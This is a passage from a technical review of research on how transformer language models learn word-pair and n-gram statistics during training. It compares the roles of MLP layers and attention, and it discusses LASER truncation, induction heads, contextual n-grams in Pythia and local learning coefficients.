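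The deleted terms may not store a generic association. When Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the weak terms of a matrix, it answered with either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong country. They suggest that a matrix can contain several conflicting answers, which together produce a generic word. If so, LASER would remove the conflict rather than a memory of "in the".

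LASER might also remove a general adjustment for word frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined six "token frequency neurons" in Pythia 410M's last MLP layer. These neurons shift the model's predictions toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Truncating that layer could therefore lower the probability of "the" by disrupting these neurons, even if the layer stored no word pairs.

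Truncation can lower accuracy as well as raise it, so it does more than remove a distraction. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example, but lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.0% to 53.8% when the prompt included eight.

To find out where Pythia first learns to predict "the", researchers would have to ablate individual layers at the early checkpoints (steps 8 to 512) and compare the effects on inputs that "the" often follows and inputs it rarely follows.

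### What the value matrix stores without MLP layers

MLP layers may learn the generic answer first only because they are available. When Chen and colleagues trained the two-layer model without MLP layers, attention had to store the generic token instead. Keeping only the strongest 5% of the terms in a part of the first layer's value matrix slightly improved predictions of the target, which suggests some of the generic association was in the weaker terms that were removed. Keeping only 1% destroyed the model's performance. The generic answer was therefore harder to separate from the rest of what the model had learned than in the models with MLP layers.

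Theorem 3 explains how one matrix can store both kinds of answer. It describes a matrix W that maps two input tokens to three outputs. The correct output is the input token itself with probability 1 − α and the generic token with probability α. Training from zero keeps the matrix in a form with only two numbers, β₁ and β₂:

| Input | Score for token 1 | Score for token 2 | Score for the generic token |
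|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | β₁ + β₂ | −β₁ + β₂ | −2β₂ |
| Token 2 | −β₁ + β₂ | β₁ + β₂ | −2β₂ |

The β₁ part distinguishes the two inputs, while the β₂ part is the same for both and separates the generic token from the other two. As training continues, β₁ grows without limit and β₂ becomes roughly −β₁/3, which keeps the probability of the generic token at α. The β₂ part is the weaker of the two terms in the singular value decomposition, so keeping only the stronger term removes it.

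For example, suppose α is 0.3 and β₁ has reached 3, which makes β₂ about −0.72. For token 1, the full matrix gives probabilities of 70% for token 1 and 30% for the generic token. The truncated matrix gives 95% and 5%, although every training example included the generic alternative. With further training, the truncated matrix's probability for the generic token falls toward zero. The proof covers values of α from 0.2 to 0.4. With larger vocabularies, the generic part may not be the weakest term, and simple truncation would then miss it.

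Attention can also store more complex associations. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that has to recall facts such as a country's capital. They proved that, under a few conditions on layer sizes, it can answer every question correctly if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters are roughly as numerous as the facts. The model can store the facts in its value matrices or in its MLP layer.

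*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests whether a trained model stores facts in its MLP layer or in attention by replacing the MLP layer with one that stores different facts and checking whether the model's answers change to match. Four design changes together were enough to make transformers rely on the MLP layer. One fixed attention's value and output matrices so that they passed information on unchanged and could not store facts.

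These results make it more plausible that Chang and Bergen's late attention parameters, at least those in the value-output matrices, actually store word pairs. But Pythia has MLP layers throughout training, so the theory doesn't explain why it would start using attention for bigrams late in the run.

### Longer training and frozen layers

Theorem 1 covers a single gradient step. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) later followed a similar task to the end of training and proved that their model approaches the lowest possible loss. After enough steps, its feed-forward layer favors the generic token and its attention layer favors the target. Their proof also allows α to exceed 0.5, which is more realistic for phrases such as "of the".

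However, the proof largely assumes the division it arrives at. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang fix the form of each matrix in advance, so the feed-forward layer can only adjust the score of the generic token. They calculate the strength of this adjustment from the training data, and they use gradient descent only to learn how strongly attention responds. The result shows that the division solves the task well, but not that an unrestricted model would learn it.

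Their experiments with 13 model variants give some reason for doubt. The variant matching Chen and colleagues' simplified model failed to reach the lowest possible loss, even without the generic token, but succeeded when the feed-forward layer also received attention's output, as in GPT-2. The fully restricted variants could predict targets that had never been the answer in training, but none of the variants that learned all their matrices freely could, so free training found different solutions from the one in the proof.

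To test what MLP layers and attention each contribute, Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze one or the other at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the model. Transformers with frozen query and key weights still formed induction heads and performed competitively at language modeling. From these and related experiments, Dong concludes that attention is largely responsible for reasoning over the context, while MLP layers memorize knowledge in collaboration with attention.

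This is more direct evidence about learning than truncating a trained model, because a frozen layer can't learn anything. The same method could test the claim about word pairs. If MLP layers are the main reason that bigram predictions appear early, freezing those layers should delay the predictions much more than freezing the value and output matrices does. The embeddings would have to stay frozen too, or at least be treated the same way in both cases, since they can learn many of the bigram statistics alone.

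## Word-pair statistics in attention-only models and in early Pythia

Chen and colleagues worked out which layer learns a generic answer first, but they used artificial text, and most of their models had an MLP layer that could store the answer. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh, Fang and Li studied a transformer with no MLP layers and calculated how its weights change during the first steps of training on ordinary text. Even without MLP layers, word pairs appear first in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores, and the attention layers start to learn them one step later.

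### Three statistics of a corpus

The calculation describes the weights with three tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The bigram mapping, B, records how often one token directly follows another. For a current token i and a next token j, its entry is

B(i, j) = P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i) / |V|

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is the share of all token pairs in the corpus that consist of i and then j. The second subtracts what a uniform guess would give, so that each row sums to zero.

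In the invented 32,000-token corpus used earlier, "the" follows 200 of the 800 occurrences of "to". With a vocabulary of 5,000, the entry in B for "to the" is about 0.0062. If "Barack" occurs 4 times and is always followed by "Obama", the entry for "Barack Obama" is only about 0.00012. "Obama" is four times as likely after "Barack" as "the" is after "to", but its entry is one-fiftieth as large because "Barack" is rare. B therefore gives the most weight to frequent pairs, even when their second word is less predictable.

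The interchangeability mapping is BᵀB, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. It links tokens that tend to follow the same tokens. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 tokens contains "red car" 6 times, "red truck" 4 times, "the car" 10 times and "the truck" 5 times. Without the centering term, the entry for "car" and "truck" is 0.006 × 0.004 + 0.010 × 0.005 = 0.000074. The entry for "car" and "wanted" is zero if no token comes directly before both. In TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, this mapping links "happy" to "sad" and "excited".

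The context mapping, Φ, links a token to all the tokens before it. In "the pond contains fish", the three words before "fish" each get a weight of 1/3, and the two words before "contains" each get 1/2. Φ averages these weights over all positions in the corpus and subtracts a centering term. In this sentence, B links "fish" only to "contains", whereas Φ also links it to "pond". The strongest links for "fish" in TinyStories include "pond", "lake" and "boat".

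### The output matrix learns first

This model represents each token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others, so it learns no embeddings. Each attention layer has a value matrix and a combined query-key matrix. The model's output matrix corresponds to Pythia's unembedding matrix, not the output matrices inside its attention heads.

Suppose all these matrices start at zero and the learning rate is η. The first three steps of gradient descent then go as follows:

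1. The model gives every token the same probability. The output matrix receives the current token as its input, and the error is the difference between the actual next token and a uniform guess. Averaged over the corpus, this gives exactly B, so the output matrix becomes ηB. The value matrices don't change, because their gradient has to pass back through an output matrix that is still zero.
2. The output matrix is no longer zero, so the value matrices receive a gradient. Attention still averages evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, which is why the context mapping appears here. Each value matrix becomes approximately η²ΦᵀBᵀ.
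3. The query-key matrices start to change. Their gradient has to pass through both the output matrix and a value matrix, which makes it much smaller.

After that, the output matrix grows by about ηB per step. The value matrices grow faster and faster, because their gradient is proportional to the current output matrix. Their total after s steps is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (s − 1) times η²ΦᵀBᵀ. This sum is s(s − 1)/2, or C(s, 2), the number of ways to choose two of s items. Theorem 4.1 gives approximate weights for every layer:

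Output matrix ≈ sη · B

Value matrices ≈ C(s, 2)η² · ΦᵀBᵀ

Query-key matrices ≈ [3C(s, 4) + 2C(s, 3)]η⁴ · Q

Q measures how much attending to an earlier token would improve the prediction at a later one, given what the output and value matrices have learned. If "fish" often comes after "the" in stories that mention a pond, Q increases attention from "the" to "pond".

The theorem also limits how far each matrix can be from its approximation. The table gives the values for 10 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and sequences of 1,000 tokens.

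| Matrices | Statistic | Coefficient | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | B | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Value | ΦᵀBᵀ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Query-key | Q | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The coefficient of the value matrices is about 220 times smaller than that of the output matrix, and the coefficient of the query-key matrices is about 50,000 times smaller again. For the query-key matrices, the possible error is about 1,500 times the coefficient. The theorem therefore proves that these matrices stay tiny, but not that they resemble Q. More steps wouldn't help, because the theorem requires a learning rate of at least one divided by the sequence length, and under that condition the possible error is always more than 100 times the coefficient, so evidence that the matrices resemble Q has to come from measurements.

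With these settings and a three-layer model, the theorem holds for only 19 steps. During those steps, no token's probability rises more than about 2% above that of a uniform guess, so the model's predictions would not yet look like language.

### What the value matrices do with word pairs

The value matrices contain B, but it only helps to express predictions about what comes anywhere after a token in a form that the output matrix can use. It isn't used to predict what comes directly after the token. When a head reads "pond", the product ΦᵀBᵀ adds a mixture of the tokens that usually come directly before words such as "fish" to the residual stream. The output matrix then turns this mixture into higher scores for "fish" and for words that are interchangeable with it.

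An MLP layer would probably learn more direct pairs. The paper doesn't include one, but the calculation extends easily to a simple feed-forward matrix that starts at zero. Like the value matrices, this matrix gets its gradient through the output matrix, so it would also start to change at the second step, with the same coefficient. However, its input is the current token alone instead of an average over the context, so it would learn BBᵀ instead of ΦᵀBᵀ. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of why attention learns the generic answer more weakly, which also depends on attention starting with an average.

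The theorem gives the same approximation for every layer. So, at least for attention weights that start near zero, it doesn't support Chang and Bergen's suggestion that larger gradients in early layers might explain where bigram subnetworks form.

### The same order in other small models

Other studies of small models also found that attention learns where to read only after other parts of the model have learned something useful. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on text in which most character pairs followed fixed frequencies but some changed from one sequence to the next. The model learned the fixed pairs first. While attention was still uniform, it also learned what to output, and the heads learned where to read afterwards. In a simplified version, the researchers froze the embeddings and unembeddings at random values, so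 the output matrix could not store the pairs. They expected a feed-forward layer to learn them instead. Where a model first stores word pairs therefore depends partly on which of its parts can change during training.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) analyzes a transformer with an MLP layer. The model classifies all its training examples correctly while its attention matrices are still close to their starting values.

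Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested whether this order is necessary. They trained a transformer with one attention head and an output layer to decide whether a string contains a certain symbol. When they trained both parts together with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output weights began to single out the symbol first, and attention had barely changed by step 31. They proved that one update to the output layer, then one to attention, then further training of the output layer is enough to learn the task. If the attention update comes first, the method fails for at least one symbol. In experiments from random starting weights, updating the output layer first gave 100% accuracy, and updating attention first gave 76%.

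The exception was a task that a single head can't express, so Han and Ghoshdastidar used four. Training only the attention weights gave 94% accuracy on it, about the same as the 93% from the output-first schedule. They suggest that with several heads, some output weights favor the right symbol by chance, so the attention weights have something to learn from immediately. The order could be less strict in Pythia too, since each of its layers has many heads.

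There is also direct evidence that Pythia departs from the order in Theorem 4.1, in which the output (unembedding) matrix learns first. He and colleagues found that this matrix lagged behind the layers in Pythia 1B at step 256. Pythia's random initial weights and its use of Adam would both reduce the matrix's lead, because the random weights let some gradient through to every layer at the first step and Adam's rescaling makes up for small gradients.

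### Tests on TinyStories

To test the theorem, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They measured the cosine similarity between each learned matrix and its predicted statistic, which treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and compares their directions. The similarity is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 for unrelated matrices of this size. It therefore measures how closely the pattern of entries in a learned matrix matches the prediction, but not how fast the matrix grows.

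With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 for any matrix in 100 passes over the data, or about 3,200 steps. The proof covers only the first five steps at this learning rate. The approximation probably lasts longer than the proof guarantees because the proof has to hold for any text, even one that repeats a single pair over and over. In real text, each pair is a small part of the total, so the weights grow more slowly. A version with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave similar results over 10 passes.

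The model got further in training with a learning rate of 0.05, and its loss fell from 8.00 nats to 5.35 over 100 passes. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. At a similarity of 0.7, the predicted statistic accounts for about half of a matrix's squared size. The model was still at an early stage, since a loss of 5.35 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 210 words.

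The researchers then removed the predicted statistic from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again.

| Statistic removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| No matrix | 5.35 |
| Query-key matrix in layer 1, 2 or 3 | 5.35, 5.35 or 5.36 |
| Value matrix in layer 1, 2 or 3 | 6.19, 6.53 or 6.52 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Without B in its output matrix, the model does worse than a uniform guess, which has a loss of about 8.01. The value matrices also matter a lot, so attention layers carry useful corpus statistics when they have no MLP layers beside them. The query-key matrices hardly matter, which suggests that the model still averages its context almost evenly.

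Some of this damage probably occurs just because the removed component makes up a large part of each matrix. Removing an equally large component in another direction would show how much of the damage is specific to B and Φ.

### Comparing the statistics with Pythia 1.4B

Pythia 1.4B has MLP layers and many heads, so its weights can't be compared directly with the three statistics. Im and colleagues instead ran the model on each token in its vocabulary by itself and recorded the residual stream before and after every layer, at ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512. Every head could attend only to that one token, so each recorded vector depends on it alone.

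For each layer, they computed the covariances between the tokens' vectors, which indicate how similarly the model represents any two tokens. They did the same for ΦᵀBᵀ, using 100,000 texts from OpenWebText, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets. To examine attention, they averaged the query-key products of all heads in a layer and used the token vectors to turn the result into a table of token pairs. They then compared the table's covariances with those of Q.

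Early in training, the token vectors matched the theory very closely in all 24 layers, and the attention tables matched in every layer except the first. The match later weakened, first in the earlier layers, and stayed fairly strong for longer in the later ones. Statistics from FineWeb, another collection of web text, gave very similar results for the token vectors.

The match for attention is less convincing than the one for the token vectors. The researchers multiplied the query-key weights by token vectors on both sides, so structure in those vectors can appear in the result even if the weights contribute nothing. The first layer is the only one that takes the raw embeddings as input, and the only one that failed to match. A comparison with random query-key matrices and the same token vectors would show how much the weights contribute.

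Word frequency may explain part of both matches. Frequent tokens strongly influence B, Φ and Q, and in the smallest Pythia model the correlation between surprisal and word frequency peaks around step 128, in the middle of this period. The paper doesn't compare Pythia with a statistic based on frequency alone. Covariances also don't capture how a layer arranges its vectors in space, so two layers could represent the same similarities between tokens but produce very different outputs when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

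Individual heads developed at different speeds. Im and colleagues examined the heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. Those in layer 2 took longest to match Q, and those in layer 13 were the first to become different from one another.

### Removing the MLP output

To see what the MLP layers contributed, the researchers repeated the comparison at each layer without that layer's MLP output, so the token vectors contained only the layer's input and the output of its attention heads. The MLP output made a clear difference only in the first layer. From layer 2 on, the match with ΦᵀBᵀ hardly changed when it was left out.

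This suggests that the first MLP layer gives Pythia's token vectors a structure that the value matrices provide in the attention-only model. The first layer's attention value and output matrices receive the same embeddings as the MLP layer and can also add something for the current token, but their output doesn't produce the same match. The result agrees with the high concentration of bigram parameters that Chang and Bergen found in the first MLP layer, and the method behind it doesn't search for masks.

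This result doesn't show that the later MLP layers are unimportant. The researchers removed only one layer's MLP output at a time, after the model had run normally, so the vectors at layer 10 still included everything the first nine MLP layers had added. Removing one output from such a large sum can't change the covariances much. For the same reason, a strong match at layer 10 without that layer's MLP output doesn't mean that layer 10's attention produced the match. To separate the contributions of attention and the MLPs, researchers would have to remove the first MLP layer's output before the rest of the model runs, or compare each layer's attention output on its own.

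### Pair statistics in attention before its late growth

In the attention-only model, word-pair statistics appear in the value matrices at the second training step. If something similar happens in Pythia, attention first acquires such statistics before its share of the bigram subnetwork grows late in training. Attention can learn these statistics directly from the text, so they don't need to come from the MLP layers.

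But these early statistics would be of little use to a bigram subnetwork. Even when a head reads only the current token, ΦᵀBᵀ raises the scores of all tokens that tend to appear later in the text, and the next token is only a small part of these. This could be why attention's share of the subnetwork is lower until it grows late in training, even if its value matrices contain pair statistics from the start. For attention to become more useful to the subnetwork, the value matrices would have to shift from the early statistic toward statistics of adjacent tokens.

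The comparison with Pythia can't show whether word-pair statistics move into attention later in training, because step 512 is less than 0.4% of the way through. Extending the comparison to later checkpoints would take little compute, since it needs only one-token inputs. If each layer's attention output came to resemble B more than ΦᵀBᵀ late in training, attention would probably be storing direct word pairs. If it resembled neither, reuse or alignment would be a more likely reason for attention's growing share.

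## Longer patterns: contextual n-grams and induction heads

Attention has to contribute more as a model learns patterns longer than a bigram, regardless of what happens to its bigram mechanism. Several groups have tracked how models learn these longer patterns in enough detail to see what happens to older mechanisms when newer ones form.

### German trigrams in Pythia 70M

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a neuron that responds to German text, in the fourth of Pythia 70M's six MLP layers. In the trained model, neurons in later layers recognize and continue n-grams common in German, but only when the German neuron is active. The researchers call these patterns contextual n-grams.

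These neurons are all in MLP layers, but they depend on attention. The token "die" could be a German article or an English verb, so the model needs attention to bring in evidence from the surrounding words. It also needs attention to predict the last token of a trigram, which depends on the two tokens before it.

To find neurons that detect German, Quirke and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations on German and English text from the European Parliament and fitted a threshold to separate the two languages. They measured how well each threshold worked with an F1 score, which is 1 if the threshold makes no mistakes. To test whether the model uses a neuron, they fixed its activation at its average on English text and measured the increase in loss. This removes the neuron's information that the text is German but keeps any constant output that later layers use.

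A neuron can affect the prediction directly, by adding to the final scores, or indirectly, by changing what later layers do. To measure the direct effect, the researchers ablated the neuron but gave every later layer its activations from a normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and gave the later layers their activations from the ablated run.

They then selected 189 German trigrams with a large indirect effect. To confirm that the model was using the trigram, they placed each one after 20 random common German tokens, so that the only other useful information in the text was that it was German. The table shows the order of events, counting the untrained model as checkpoint 0.

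| Checkpoint | Training step | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | The model learns almost all the trigrams, and German neurons form |
| 13 | 3,000 | The main German neuron reaches an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating this neuron raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | The neuron's F1 score is 0.97, and the trigrams begin to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating the neuron raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

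Both parts of the circuit were useful before they were connected. The German neuron directly raised the scores of common German tokens, and the model could already predict the trigrams without the neuron. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the trigrams.

Some of this growth could come from how Quirke and colleagues chose the trigrams. If they selected the ones that depended most on the neuron in the final model, we would expect weaker dependence at other checkpoints. But the effect also grew on ordinary German text, which this selection doesn't affect.

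It is unclear why the connection formed, since the model's trigram predictions barely improved after checkpoint 10. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it reduces interference. A model has to represent far more n-grams than it has neurons, so unrelated text can partly activate the wrong n-gram. Requiring German context would prevent some of these errors.

This example makes it harder to use ablations to detect migration. The German neuron doesn't store any of the trigrams, but provides a condition that the trigram mechanism has come to require. Ablating it therefore hardly affects trigram predictions early in training but affects them a great deal later, which would also happen if trigram prediction had spread to the neuron. Attention could become important for bigram predictions in the same way, without storing any word pairs.

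The study also shows that a model can contain information without using it. 229 neurons detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. Most of the early ones stopped detecting German between checkpoints 10 and 15.

### How an induction head works

Contextual n-grams are patterns from the training data. Attention can also find patterns in the text that the model is currently reading. Suppose this text contains a token A followed by a token B, and A later occurs again. An induction head predicts that B will follow again, which researchers write as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. This takes two attention layers:

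1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer reads the token before it and adds a copy of A to the residual stream. This position now contains the information "B, preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys from positions whose preceding token was A, so the head reads the position of B.
3. The head's value and output matrices copy B, which raises its score as the next token. (Copy-suppression heads do the opposite and lower the scores of tokens that have already occurred.)

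D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what a more general version of this circuit computes. In their construction, several heads in the first layer each copy the token from a fixed distance back. A head in the second layer then compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before every earlier position. If all k places count equally, each earlier position gets a weight of

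weight = e^(β × number of matching tokens)

where β depends on the size of the attention weights. The probability of a token is the total weight of the positions where it occurs, divided by the total weight of all positions.

For example, suppose k = 2, β = 2 and the text ends in "my old". At one earlier point in the text, both preceding tokens match and the next word is "car". At four others, only one token matches, and the next word is "house" three times and "car" once. At 20 more, neither token matches, and the next word is something else. The weights are about 54.6 for a full match, 7.4 for a partial match and 1 for no match, so "car" gets a probability of 60% and "house" gets 21%. If β were very large, only the full match would count, and "car" would get 100%.

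At large β, the circuit is thus an n-gram model built from the prompt alone. At smaller β, it also uses partial matches, much as practical n-gram models mix in the statistics of shorter n-grams. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and found the attention patterns their construction predicts.

### Pairs from the corpus and pairs from the prompt

An induction head that matches a single token (k = 1) uses pair statistics from the prompt, whereas a bigram mechanism has to store which tokens tend to follow which in the training corpus. The induction head only needs a general rule for matching and copying, so it works even on random tokens that never occurred together in training.

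The invented scores below show how the two can coexist. "Karenina" often follows "Anna" in the corpus, but the prompt may be about someone called Anna Petrov.

| Prompt | Corpus pairs (Karenina / Petrov) | Induction head (Karenina / Petrov) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna", with no earlier mention | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| "Anna Petrov … Anna" | 3 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 3 / 5 |

On the second prompt, the model predicts "Petrov", which a bigram model would not, although its own bigram mechanism works exactly as before. A model can therefore start to use pairs from the prompt without moving or losing the pairs it has stored. If we ablated the induction head, "Karenina" would become the top prediction again.

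An induction head's predictions depend on more than the current token, so they are not bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen's subnetwork search rewards agreement with corpus bigrams, and an induction head would often move predictions away from those bigrams. Induction heads therefore probably do not explain attention's growing share of the subnetwork.

Induction heads can still make a model look better at bigrams, because they can get the pair statistics from the sequence itself. This is a plausible reason for Pythia 12B's late improvement on Belrose and colleagues' bigram text.

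### Five stages in a small attention-only model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They divided its training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss low.

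Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit of very small ε

For a single parameter w and a loss of w², the allowed settings form an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε shrinks the interval by a factor of √2, so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A higher λ therefore means that it takes more information to specify the model's parameters.

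For a real model, the researchers estimate the coefficient by making many small random changes to the parameters, favoring changes that keep the loss low, and measuring the average increase in loss. They then set the stage boundaries at the points where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling.

| Stage | Main development |
|---|---|
| LM1 (steps 0–900) | The model learns bigrams |
| LM2 (steps 900–6,500) | Position information becomes useful, and the model learns common n-grams |
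| LM3 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using the prompt |
| LM5 (to step 50,000) | Training converges |

At the end of the bigram stage, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the corpus bigram distribution was still about 0.3 nats (0.4 bits). The model therefore mostly learns bigram statistics during this stage but doesn't become an exact bigram model.

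A later study by some of the same researchers describes the model, early in training, as behaving first like a transformer with no layers and then like one with a single layer. A transformer with no layers can at best predict bigrams, so this model seems to learn bigrams before attention contributes much. The model has no MLP layers, so it provides no evidence about what a first MLP layer would have learned.

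Other training runs produced similar stages. But the coefficient is only defined at a minimum of the loss, and a model partway through training usually isn't at one. The stages are more convincing because they coincide with changes in the model's predictions and attention heads, which the researchers measured separately.

### Why training can pause at shorter patterns

In some small models, the loss stays almost level for long periods and then drops quickly. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explain in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* why this can happen when a model has learned only part of an n-gram. They studied artificial sequences, each with its own n-gram probabilities, which the model has to estimate from the prompt.

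A pair and a trigram illustrate their explanation. Suppose B follows A 90% of the time if the token before A was X and 10% of the time if it was Y, and that both cases are equally common. A model that uses only A does best by giving B a probability of 50%, which is 40 points too low after X and 40 points too high after Y. Any parameter that affects both predictions in the same way gets two opposite gradients, which cancel.

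To improve, the model has to distinguish X from Y, which requires an attention head that reads one token further back. But as in Chen and colleagues' model, changing where the head reads has no effect while its value matrix is zero. If the next layer also ignores the head's output, changing the value matrix has no effect either. Using that output doesn't help until the value matrix is nonzero, so neither change gets a gradient.

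Varre and colleagues prove that parameter settings for these shorter n-grams are near-stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. The gradient reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Training can eventually leave such a point because of random variation or the curvature of the loss, but the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

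They also trained a two-layer model on trigrams with a vocabulary of five tokens. Both heads in its first layer initially spread their attention evenly. At the next plateau, both read the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram model of the prompt. One head then shifted to the token two positions back while the other kept reading the previous token, so the model learned the longer pattern by reusing a duplicate head.

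The cancellation argument also applies to pairs stored from a corpus, but we shouldn't expect a long plateau at the bigram stage in Pythia. Its attention heads start with small random weights and already pass on some mixture of the earlier tokens when training begins, which fits Pythia's short bigram phase.

### Patterns that move between attention layers

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 heads of the same two-layer model learned. It refines the coefficient in two ways. One version changes only a single head's parameters, to measure how much information that head contains. The other measures the loss on different text, to measure how much of this information is relevant to that text. On computer code, for example, the coefficient is higher for the induction heads and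 lower for most other heads in the second layer.

Most of the heads store multigrams, common sequences of tokens, usually three or four, that may have gaps between them, such as "keep … safe" or an opening bracket and its closing bracket. To track the simplest multigrams, Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can only have learned simple patterns. Starting around stage LM3, the coefficient fell on this text relative to normal text. By the end of training, this relative decline was much larger in the first layer's multigram heads than in the second layer's.

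Wang and colleagues concluded that the first-layer heads lose some simple multigrams and start to support the second layer. Ablations support this conclusion. One first-layer head helped with a varied set of patterns at step 8,500 but mainly with brackets by the end of training. A second-layer head specialized in closing brackets, and for nested brackets it came to depend on the first-layer multigram heads. When the researchers replaced only the input it received from those heads, its predictions got worse. They call this combination of heads the multigram circuit.

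The paper also lists individual multigrams that migrated from the first layer to the second between steps 8,500 and 50,000. This comes closest so far to transfer, because it shows that training can move a stored pattern. But these patterns moved between attention layers in a tiny model with no MLP layers, and the paper doesn't report what share of patterns moved.

In this model, the heads that later became induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500. They lost much of this role as they specialized in using the prompt. A model with only 16 heads may have to give up some corpus statistics to make room for prompt statistics. Pythia 1B is less constrained because it has 128 heads as well as MLP layers.

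One first-layer head helped with multigrams early in training and later attended mostly to its own position. Such a head could make bigram predictions, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this one does. If Pythia's heads changed in the same way, attention could become more useful to a bigram subnetwork late in training.

### Pythia 410M's attention after the bigram stage

In larger models too, better-than-bigram predictions are linked to the development of attention. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much attention each token in a text receives, averaged over all heads and all positions that could attend to it. Mostly the same tokens receive the most attention across fully trained models, even when the models have different architectures and training data.

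To see when this agreement develops, they compared 28 checkpoints of Pythia 410M with the average of four trained models from other families on 60 passages from the Pile, after removing the effect of a token's position. The correlation stayed near zero until Pythia's loss fell below that of a bigram model, at 2.51 bits per character. It then rose quickly and nearly reached its final value of 0.84 by step 8,000.

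We would expect this if a model's attention settles on the same tokens as other models' attention only once it helps to predict something that token pairs can't. The exact threshold is less informative, because Maiorca and colleagues built their bigram model from only 440 other passages. A bigram model built from the whole Pile would have a lower loss, so Pythia would pass it later. Maiorca and colleagues also followed only one training run of one model.

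The shared pattern doesn't come from attention itself. The researchers measured how strongly each input token affects later predictions in Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention. In the Mamba models, these effects had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the transformers' shared attention pattern, compared with 0.50 for a transformer tested in the same way. The text apparently determines which earlier tokens are useful, and attention is one way of using them.

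### Induction heads and attention sinks in billion-parameter models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its MLP parameters. Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints per model, using sequences of random tokens in which a pair AB occurs once and A then occurs again. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get if the head attended evenly to every position.

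| Model | Total training tokens | At least three induction heads by | Overlap between first and final induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion tokens | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3.0 trillion | 23 billion tokens | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5.1 trillion | 20 billion tokens | 0.29 |

These are upper limits, because the heads may have formed between two checkpoints. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and OLMo already had some induction heads at 10 billion. In a separate measurement of Pythia 1B, one head gave B about 125 times the even share by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The model's first strong induction heads may therefore have formed between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has no checkpoints.

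The overlap in the last column is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set. It is only about a third in each model, so the heads behind the ability kept changing after it first appeared early in training. In OLMo, the change came from new heads joining, while in the other two models strong early heads also dropped out.

In Pythia 1B, some induction heads replaced others during training, so the change happened entirely within attention. At the start, the two strongest heads gave B 172 and 164 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The first remained a strong induction head, while the second declined to roughly the threshold. Another head, which showed no sign of induction at first, ended at 113 times the even share. Xu found that ablating the heads that would later decline lowered accuracy on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points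 early in training but made no clear difference at the end.

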